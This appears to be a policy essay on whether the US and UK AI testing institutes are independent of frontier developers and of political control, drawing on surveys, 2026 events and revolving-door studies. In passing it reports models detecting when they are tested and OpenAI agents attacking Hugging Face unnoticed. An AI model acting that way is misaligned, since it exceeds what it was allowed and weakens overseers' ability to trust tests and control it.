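| Person | Job | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Blames some public unease on the industry's failure to explain AI's benefits |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Thinks a race to self-improving AI is risky; favours voluntary slowing and binding rules |
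| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Wants mandatory government vetting before release |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder and policy head, Anthropic | Warns that AI is unpredictable, while stressing agreement with the White House |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade |
| Jacob Coxon | Former training researcher, OpenAI and Anthropic | Thinks neither company is acting responsibly |

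Critics who say recruits are too relaxed about AI and those who say they are too alarmed may therefore be thinking of different recruits. A researcher from Hubinger's team would probably worry more about loss of control than someone who had worked on products at OpenAI, where Coxon said staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

Concern extends beyond a few prominent people, but it is hard to say how far. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, by Nolan's count, called for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer put the number at more than 1,100. Either figure is large for a petition, but the signatories must be a minority of the workforce across the companies, since more than 1,300 people answered a single staff survey at Anthropic the following month.

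### What surveys show

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

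| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

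Safety researchers' views do differ from those of other experts, as the critics say. But people in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, so working for a company does not by itself go with alarm. Other experts also took the risks seriously. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (last row).

These figures call for caution because only seven safety researchers seem to have answered the questions, judging by their averages, which are all whole numbers of sevenths. Most of them had come through a fellowship in Cambridge, so they may not resemble safety staff at frontier developers. Field also collected the answers before the incidents of 2026.

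Larger surveys make Hubinger's estimate look less extreme. Field cites a survey of thousands of researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which about 40% of respondents gave AI progress more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In the same group's 2022 survey, according to Nolan, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Since the estimates doubled with the wording of the question, they are too unreliable to settle whose view is correct. Hubinger's estimate also has a ten-year limit, which makes it more alarming than the same number without a time limit.

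The public also worries about AI, but mostly about things other than loss of control. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and their most common fears were losing jobs (64%) and relying on AI to think for them (56%). They worried about criminal use and surveillance much more often than about AI acting on its own, according to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey. This supports the critics' claim that insiders have different priorities from the public, although the number of people who fear a danger is a poor guide to how likely it is.

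*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a company's staff with the public, but its main findings concern capabilities and jobs, not catastrophe. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults. The two groups rated today's AI similarly but had very different expectations of future AI. On average, Anthropic employees thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, compared with 28% among other workers.

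In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Fear of losing control may likewise rise with how capable people expect AI to become. If so, insiders and outsiders disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, and less about what would be dangerous if it did.

### Why insiders might be more worried

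Even if safety researchers are unusually worried, they could still be right. New evidence would affect their worry differently depending on where the worry comes from.

The people who choose to work on safety may be those who already fear AI, in which case working with new models would add little to their worry. Or they may pick up the worry from colleagues. A researcher who moved from Anthropic to the civil service would then gradually come to think like a civil servant, even if models were behaving no better.

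Insiders may also have better information, because they see models before release and watch safeguards fail. If so, they should change their minds sooner than outsiders, becoming less alarmed after good results as well as more alarmed after bad ones. Outsiders who saw the same results should move towards the insiders' view.

Existing evidence does not distinguish well between these explanations. Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety research ideas. Of these experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI would tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal. Reading about such ideas may have persuaded people, but worried people are also more likely to read about them, and a close-knit group could teach its members both the vocabulary and the fear. The Anthropic survey offers little support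 for the information explanation when it comes to current models, since staff and the public rated those similarly.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, shows that people in this community can change their minds. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he argued that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers depended on them. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of the book *Superintelligence* very compelling, but still considered AI safety a high priority. A critic could say that he kept the group's conclusion after giving up its main argument, though he could equally have had other good reasons for it.

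Reassuring test results are especially hard to interpret. Coxon told Axios that models detecting when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. A worried official can therefore dismiss a good result by saying that the model behaved well because it was being tested. This will sometimes be correct, but if the official can always say it, no test could make them less worried.

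The institutes could guard against this by asking staff to write down, before a major test, which results would raise or lower their estimate of the risk and by how much. The critics would have evidence if former company employees raised their estimates after bad results but never lowered them after good ones. If they revised their estimates in both directions, and their colleagues' estimates moved closer to theirs after seeing the same data, that would suggest they had brought knowledge rather than just alarm.

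### What the 2026 incidents change

In 2023 critics could reasonably call loss of control speculative. That is harder to do after OpenAI's agents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, attacked Hugging Face without their developers noticing. People who had warned that models might act this way deserve some credit.

An incident still does not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one official puts the chance at 10% and another at 1%, and both think such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each should then triple their odds of catastrophe. The more worried official moves from 10% to 25% and the less worried one from 1% to about 3%, so the gap between them grows from nine percentage points to about 22.

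They might also disagree about the factor of three. They could give the incident less weight if they expect ordinary mistakes in test design to cause many escapes on the way to safe AI, or more weight if they are struck by the agents' coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, which suggests people still had control over the wider process. Evidence that agents had resisted a shutdown, or had stayed hidden while people were looking for them, would bear more directly on whether people could stop a system that was trying to avoid being stopped.

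## The argument that political control and access matter more than staff background

Officials' views about AI affect policy only if the officials keep their jobs, can test the models and are allowed to report what they find. One can therefore argue that the main threats to an institute's independence come from the people who can dismiss its leaders, refuse it access to models or stop it from publishing, rather than from where its staff used to work.

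In 2026, the White House had the US center's new director removed, halted the center's public reports, and asked American developers to keep new models from the UK institute. Only the director's removal had anything to do with where someone used to work.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Political pressure on the American institute began early in President Trump's second term. In February 2025 the administration targeted it in mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). The institute was vulnerable because it was about a year old and recent recruits are the easiest federal employees to dismiss. A week earlier, at a Paris summit to which the institute's staff had not been invited, Vice President Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

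In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction, but gave no reason. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but both could be right about the decision, since the department may have changed direction because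 the White House objected.

Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, for CNN, that the company had refused to remove safeguards that kept the military from using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview the same month. The government was apparently willing to use Anthropic's most powerful model but not to let the company's former employee run the testing.

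Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, said that Burns had sold Anthropic shares. If Burns had sold all of them, he had already dealt with the simplest conflict of interest. For any remaining conflicts, he would usually have stepped back from decisions about Anthropic for a time. That would have been awkward for a director, because Anthropic is one of the main companies the center tests. Still, his removal looks more like a result of the dispute with Anthropic than an attempt to enforce conflict-of-interest rules.

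### The halt to public reports

On 5 May the center announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan.

The announcement disappeared from the center's website within days. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for it to be deleted because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning. The White House also told the center to stop communicating with the public or meeting with other agencies.

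The order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) says the order told the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The order therefore gave an intelligence chief control over the kind of results that the center had been producing and publishing.

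A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center could continue testing models and sharing its results within government.

The administration feared that people would use models like Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons, which was a serious reason for caution. A detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help such people. But the UK institute had published scores for Mythos Preview in April without giving attackers a usable method, so security doesn't explain why all the American reports had to stop. Rivalry between agencies may have contributed, since some officials told the Journal that the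 order was giving a new group work that the center already did.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. He praised the center's work on the weaknesses of Chinese models and cited two of its evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

Those findings were useful to the American government and unlikely to upset American companies, so they are weak evidence that the center was free to publish unwelcome results even before the halt. A harsh public report on an American model that the White House wanted to promote would have been stronger evidence.

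### The center's part in the dispute over Anthropic's models

The center could still influence decisions in private. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because of concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes the three weeks of work that followed. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and, according to an American official, wanted to show that it had already fixed the problem. The center and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, so the company made more. The models returned on 1 July.

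In that case, government experts rejected a company's assurances and got results. But the center had little say in the original decision. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, but other people made the decision. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to Bessent, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

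Political control could also make the center too hard on a company, especially one the administration dislikes. Anthropic said the government had overreacted and its actions had no technical basis. The center's verdict on the fixes may have been fair, but outsiders cannot check because it did not publish the tests. The halt therefore removed evidence that could have protected the center from accusations of political bias, as well as evidence that critics of the companies wanted.

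### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

Chris Fall resigned in July after three months as director. A Commerce Department official called his appointment temporary and said that Arvind Raman, now acting director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. A search that began before the resignation would support the claim that the appointment was temporary. But in April the department's spokesman had called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the statement Mitchell quoted didn't mention a time limit. Nobody has publicly linked Fall's departure to the halt in publication.

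In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News, and Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have had little reason to do that, though OpenAI might also have preferred a familiar testing body to the NSA.

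According to Reuters, the three senior officials whom the administration planned in October to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been in April, the month Burns was removed, so the White House's role may have become more formal before the public could see it.

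Former officials told the Associated Press in November about informal reporting to a White House office, which may be part of the same arrangement. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. In a separate dispute, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the voluntary testing scheme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit that sued for the documents.

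### Whether closeness to the White House could help

Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could make the center more prominent and perhaps better funded. The events of June support part of this argument, because the people deciding whether to withdraw Anthropic's models were in or near the White House, while the specialists were in a small unit of the Commerce Department. An unnamed White House official gave a similar reason for the October plan, saying that coordination problems with Commerce showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions.

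Moving its leaders would also make the center harder to bypass. Officials disagree about whether it or the NSA should run the tests. Some of Gold's sources thought that only the center had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. The center has roughly 30 people, according to Gold, so it can't easily win an argument with a large intelligence agency unless someone powerful takes its side.

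More money is less certain, because Congress sets the center's budget. The bill that Transformer considered most likely to help, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the center's funding to only $20 million. It would also write the center's existing duties into law, which Transformer argues would help protect the center from a hostile administration and attract staff.

The law would have to be fairly specific to protect the center's independence. An act that only established the center would make it harder to abolish, but the White House could still replace its director or stop its reports. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the center to publish results by a deadline, with a narrow exception for dangerous details. With those protections, the center could work closely with the White House at less risk to its independence. Without them, officials who gain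 influence by moving to the White House also depend more on the people they advise.

### Britain's 17 days without new American models

In Britain, the most serious threat to the institute's access came from a foreign government. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models first, explaining that this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

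The administration dropped the request in October. Developers could again share unreleased models with Britain without getting into trouble with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

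The companies' share of the responsibility is less clear. Butcher says the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. But in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the technology reporter Kelly (2026) counted the September case as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. Anthropic may therefore have made the earlier decision on its own. Either way, the institute had no legal power to require access.

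This is strong evidence that access can matter more than staffing. The institute had senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and presumably good contacts at the companies. It still lost access, and a minister rather than a former colleague got it back.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take this access for granted and should do more work that does not need it. They suggest that it do research on verification and help Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test AI systems and check safety claims. The institute could set standards for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify firms that meet them.

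That would make the institute less dependent on frontier developers, but it could create a new conflict of interest. The government thinks the assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute responsible for helping assurance firms grow might hesitate to say publicly that one of them had missed a dangerous fault. The US center already has a similar problem, since it has to promote American AI as well as test it.

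### Research agreements and company money

The UK's AI Security Institute also works with the developers it tests. On its website, it advertises "priority access to top models" and a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, which it says deepens their partnership. Britain's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic also involves the institute.

Joint research lets the institute run some experiments that need a company's computing power or full access to a model, and a company is more likely to use safeguards that its own researchers helped to test. But staff who publish a paper with DeepMind in the spring and evaluate its model in the summer have reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if they came from GCHQ or a university. The institute could assign joint research and evaluation to separate teams, or publish a list of staff who do both.

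Companies also fund some of the research that the institute organises. Its alignment grants programme, the Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers, and OpenAI joined later. The grants go to outside researchers, so this is a much weaker tie than paying the testers' salaries. It could still affect which questions receive money, and losing a large backer would hurt the programme. The institute should therefore publish how much each company contributes and whether that company has any say in choosing projects.

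Institutes need these relationships to test closed models. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, because its developer has released it for download. In a recent comparison of hacking abilities, the UK institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The developers of those two models could not have prevented that finding by withdrawing access. But the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly closed, so an institute limited to open-weight models would usually be studying abilities that closed models had reached months earlier.

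### Who decides what Britain publishes

The UK institute has continued to publish while the US center has been silent. Companies also publish some of the UK institute's findings in the documents that accompany their models. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had found, and none credited to the US center. The difference may partly reflect the UK institute's larger staff and budget. The US center may also have findings that stayed within government.

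The AI Security Institute sent a letter of advice to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, on 29 November, and his office published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The office could have kept the letter private, so its publication is evidence of Burnham's support for openness rather than of the institute's right to publish without him.

The institute also has little formal distance from ministers. Burnham abolished the science department that housed it, and according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. The Labour peer Smith explained that the scale of change in AI called for an approach "from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. The White House official quoted in October gave much the same reason for moving the American officials.

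In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's two jobs, as vice-chair of the institute and adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall AI strategy, including the pursuit of growth. Her holding both jobs shows how close the institute now is to policymaking. She can bring the institute's findings directly to the people making policy, but she may also have to help defend decisions that those findings call into question.

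The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition of the science department a mistake because it split responsibilities among three departments. How it happened matters more for the AI institute's independence, because a prime minister was able to move the whole institute within months of taking office without a new act of Parliament, and a less sympathetic successor could move it again.

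### What parliamentary committees want

British politicians have noticed how much the institute's access depends on companies' goodwill. In a September letter to ministers, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In The House magazine in October, Taylor credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but said it was "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew. The institute has to be useful to MPs who want stricter rules without alarming the companies that give it access.

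MPs heard from several sides of the argument at a hearing on 13 October. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, appeared first, alongside former OpenAI staff. Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff, then represented Anthropic. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, appeared last, with the top official of the Cabinet Office, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). De Zoete had to answer MPs' questions in public, which is a real form of accountability. But civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers, so Irving could criticise government policy more freely than he could have while working for the government.

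The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It praised the institute and named ten gaps in Britain's rules, several of which bear directly on its independence:

| Gap named by the committee | What the institute has to rely on now |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain models | Agreements that companies can end |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Its own tests, when it gets the model |
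| No mandatory incident reporting | Companies choosing to disclose |
| No power to restrict or halt release | Persuading the company or ministers |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees willing to risk speaking out |

None of the ten gaps concerns where the institute's staff come from. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that the government should protect both. MPs were evidently less worried about former employees of AI companies than about whether the institute could see a model and whether anyone could act on the results.

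The committee also stressed that the institute is not a regulator, and that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government accountable to Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had gone further in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), examined gaps in existing protections. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the joint committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain.

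Keeping such a regulator separate from the institute makes sense. Companies may speak less openly to testers who can fine them, and testers may be reluctant to admit uncertainty if their findings could end up in court. With separate bodies, the institute could concentrate on the evidence while the regulator made the rules. But the regulator would need its own experts, or it would depend on the institute as the institute now depends on companies. Creating a regulator could also lead more people to move between companies and government, an effect that some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed expected from binding AI rules.

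The government's formal reply is not due until January 2027, since ministers normally have two months to answer such a report. Its earlier statements left most options open. Narayan (2026) told the committee in September that ministers were keeping the full range of interventions "under consideration". A month later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The amendments Butcher reported would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, but would not give the institute a right to test anything.

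In that speech Narayan recalled the early factory laws, which achieved little because the state had no inspectors to enforce them until 1833. The UK institute has the opposite problem, with expert inspectors but no law giving them access to AI companies. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that officials who appeared on 13 October admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

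### Removing company ties can increase political control

Burns's removal shows that fewer company ties do not necessarily mean more independence. It eliminated one possible source of bias, his past at Anthropic, but it also showed every later director that the White House could end the appointment within days. A successor with no company background might be less likely to favour Anthropic but more likely to avoid findings the president would dislike.

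The center's later history fits this argument. Its public reports stopped under Fall, who came from MITRE and government science, and had not resumed under Raman, an academic engineer. Paul Christiano, the only other senior leader known to have worked at a frontier developer, had recused himself from model evaluations. By late summer, Gold described him as a former adviser. If company alumni were the main obstacle to independence, the center should have become freer to speak during this period.

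| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership in 2026 | One change, when Beaumont returned to GCHQ | Burns removed, Fall resigned, no permanent director since |
| Senior company alumni | Several in technical posts | Very few, and none free to work on model tests |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, interrupted for 17 days | Voluntary, with five developers |
| Public results | Continued throughout the year | Halted in June |
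| Duties set out in law | No | No |

This comparison of two institutes calls for caution, because the UK one also has far more money and staff and mostly tests products made abroad. A British minister who publishes bad news about an American model annoys a foreign company, whereas an American official who does so may annoy one that the president regards as a national asset. That difference could explain much of the contrast even if both institutes had the same staff and rules.

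The argument is also weaker on what happens before a report reaches a minister. Political freedom lets an institute publish what its testers find, but it doesn't make them look harder or ask better questions. An institute with a secure director, guaranteed access and a right to publish could still produce lenient reports if its staff trusted their old employers too much. Political control often determines whether anyone hears an institute's judgement, and the events of 2026 are much better evidence of that than of how company ties affect the judgement's quality. Outsiders can see that a web page has been deleted, but they can't see a test that nobody thought to run.

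### Whether law or political support protects the UK institute

Britain's steadier record owes more to political support than to law. The institute has worked under three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham. They changed its name and its department, but none of them closed it, and none is known to have stopped it from publishing. Narayan attends cabinet and lobbied for the institute's access. All of this could change without a vote in Parliament.

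The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives the institute some protection. It requires the civil service to appoint people on merit and to follow a code of political impartiality, so a minister cannot simply fill the institute with supporters. But the law does not give the institute's director a fixed term, require developers to cooperate, or guarantee that the institute's findings will be published.

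A finding that embarrassed the British government would test the institute's independence better than anything that has happened publicly so far. The institute might, for example, find a serious fault in a model that ministers were about to introduce across the civil service. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for both the institute and the government's own use of AI, so it would have to decide how to handle a report against its own plans. If the institute published promptly and its director kept the job, that would suggest its independence extends beyond findings about foreign companies.

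A legal right to test models would help, although it would not settle every dispute with the US government. When the White House asked a developer in September not to share its model with Britain, the developer could have cited a legal duty to share it, had one existed. An American export ban would be harder to resist, and the Commerce Department had already used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. Britain could then bar the company from selling an untested model there, but it would lose the model as well as the chance to test it.

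## What studies of other regulators found about officials from industry

Nobody has measured whether company ties affect the judgement of AI testers, but researchers have studied similar ties at agencies that make thousands of comparable decisions, such as checking company accounts or granting patents. The effect depended on whether officials had come from industry or later left for it. One large study found that officials from industry caught fewer errors when reviewing the accounts of a former employer's clients, while studies of industry experience in general gave mixed results. Officials who later left for industry were often at least as strict as their colleagues, but patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them.

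### Officials who came from industry

The most detailed evidence on officials who came from industry comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. SEC accountants review the accounts that companies publish. Most of these reviewers used to work for one of the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most public companies, so a former Deloitte accountant will sometimes review accounts that Deloitte has approved.

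In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) collected the work histories of more than 250 of these accountants and studied over 19,000 reviews. They looked at accounts that companies later had to correct, so that they knew there had been an error to catch. Teams that included someone who had come from the company's audit firm were about 30% less likely to catch it. These teams asked fewer questions about the parts that were wrong, and their questions were less likely to lead to a correction.

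The gap looks wider in the version that *The Accounting Review* accepted in 2026. According to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, teams without a connection caught 32% of errors, while teams with one caught 16% to 19%.

One of the researchers stresses in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* (McCombs School of Business) that this happens even when the reviewer has no financial stake in the firm and no continuing relationship with it. Toynbee suspects it is unconscious, though a career motive is still possible because some reviewers may have hoped to return to their old firm. Still, this is the closest thing to a measurement of the shared assumptions that worry critics of the AI institutes, and selling shares would not have prevented the effect.

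The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. It was weaker among people who had worked somewhere else between the accounting firm and the SEC. In their first year, reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their old firm audited. By their second year the chance was 25%, so the SEC seems to avoid these assignments only at the start.

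The study's data leave out errors that nobody discovered. Also, 76% of the reviewers had a Big Four connection, so many of the teams without a tie to a company's auditor probably included people from one of the other three firms. The researchers therefore measured leniency towards a particular former employer, and their results do not show that the SEC would have caught more errors if it had hired nobody from accounting firms.

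Blann (2023), in *Does the Financial Experience of SEC Regional Directors Impact SEC Investigations?*, examined how the number of investigations changed when SEC regional offices came under directors with practical experience in finance, which most directors lacked. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Blann found that directors with this experience opened 62% more investigations. That was four or five extra per office each year, which implies that other directors opened about seven. More investigations are not always better, but Blann also found that these were more efficient and had greater consequences. The result supports hiring for expertise, but it doesn't show that a former employee would be tough on an old employer, because experience in finance is a much looser tie than having worked for the company under investigation.

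A study of the SEC's trial lawyers found that having come from a private law firm had no effect in either direction. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) mainly examined lawyers who left the agency, but it also looked at where lawyers had worked before. It had this information for 195 observations, each covering one lawyer's work on one case, and 141 of those involved someone from a private law firm. Cases brought by these lawyers ended with similar damages, criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives to those brought by their colleagues. But work history was missing for another 471 observations, and a sample of 195 could easily miss a moderate effect.

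*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and distinguished three kinds of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Identification and sympathy were instead associated with hoping to get a job in the industry later. But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how toughly they actually enforced the rules. If AI testers are similar, a survey finding them sympathetic to frontier developers would be weak evidence that they test models leniently.

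The oldest studies concern the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms. Gormley in 1979 and Cohen in 1986 examined whether commissioners from the industry supported it more than other commissioners did. Later researchers disagree about what the two found. According to deHaan and colleagues, both concluded that industry experience made commissioners more supportive. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, agree about Gormley but say Cohen found that an industry background was unimportant.

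The economist Ernesto Dal Bó raised a more basic objection, that it is hard to separate the effect of a commissioner's career from that of party affiliation. A president who dislikes regulation may appoint a former broadcaster who dislikes it too, and that commissioner might have voted the same way without having worked in broadcasting. The same difficulty applies to the US center, since the White House has shown that it will remove a director whose background it dislikes.

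According to NewsLab, research on 7,530 speeches and statements by FCC commissioners between 1994 and 2017 found that ties to the industry, before or after office, affected the topics commissioners raised. This resembles the complaint that people from AI companies bring a particular list of risks into government, but it doesn't establish whether the industry shaped the commissioners' interests or hired people who already had them.

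Most arguments about officials from industry focus on senior people. In *Revolving Elites*, for example, Cox and Thomas (2019) warned that the heads of the SEC's divisions might bring cultural biases with them. Kubic and colleagues' results suggest that the backgrounds of ordinary reviewers matter too. For the AI institutes, the biographies of a few directors therefore can't make up for the lack of published figures on technical staff.

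### Why a future job can make an official softer or tougher

Economists call it rent-seeking when officials go easy on a possible future employer. The human capital hypothesis is that officials instead work harder to show their skills. Their behavior depends on whether the employer is paying for leniency or skill.

Suppose an official is reviewing a company's product, and a job at that company would be worth £200,000 more to the official than staying in government. The official can write a lenient report or a tough one, and would pay £4,000 to avoid the extra work the tough one takes.

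| | Company wants goodwill and contacts | Company wants skill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job after a lenient report | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of a job after a tough report | 10% | 15% |
| Expected gain from a lenient report | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected gain from a tough report, minus the extra work | £16,000 | £26,000 |
| Better choice for the official's career | Lenient, by £14,000 | Tough, by £6,000 |

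The job and the salary are the same in both columns. With no prospect of a job, an official who cared only about money and effort would write the lenient report and save £4,000. Closing the revolving door would therefore make this official tougher only by reducing the gain from leniency, not by rewarding the extra work. In the right-hand column, it would make the official more lenient.

Few people would do this arithmetic, and nobody has to offer a deal for the prospect of a job to matter. An official might simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for work. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) uses a theoretical model of utility regulation to show that moves between regulators and companies can also improve how the regulated companies perform.

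The two motives should lead to different behaviour. An official who wants to display skill has reason to be thorough with every company, while one who seeks favour has reason to be lenient only with likely employers. The best way to detect favour-seeking is therefore to compare how the same official treats different companies.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

Tabakovic and Wollmann made this comparison at the US Patent and Trademark Office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners there decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much it covers. Many of them later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in each specialist unit, so examiners cannot easily choose strong applications from a firm they like.

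One study of patent examiners covered 1.02 million applications, of which examiners granted 63%. The researchers matched examiners with the law firms that later hired them, and adjusted for how generous each examiner was and how good each firm's applications were. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms.

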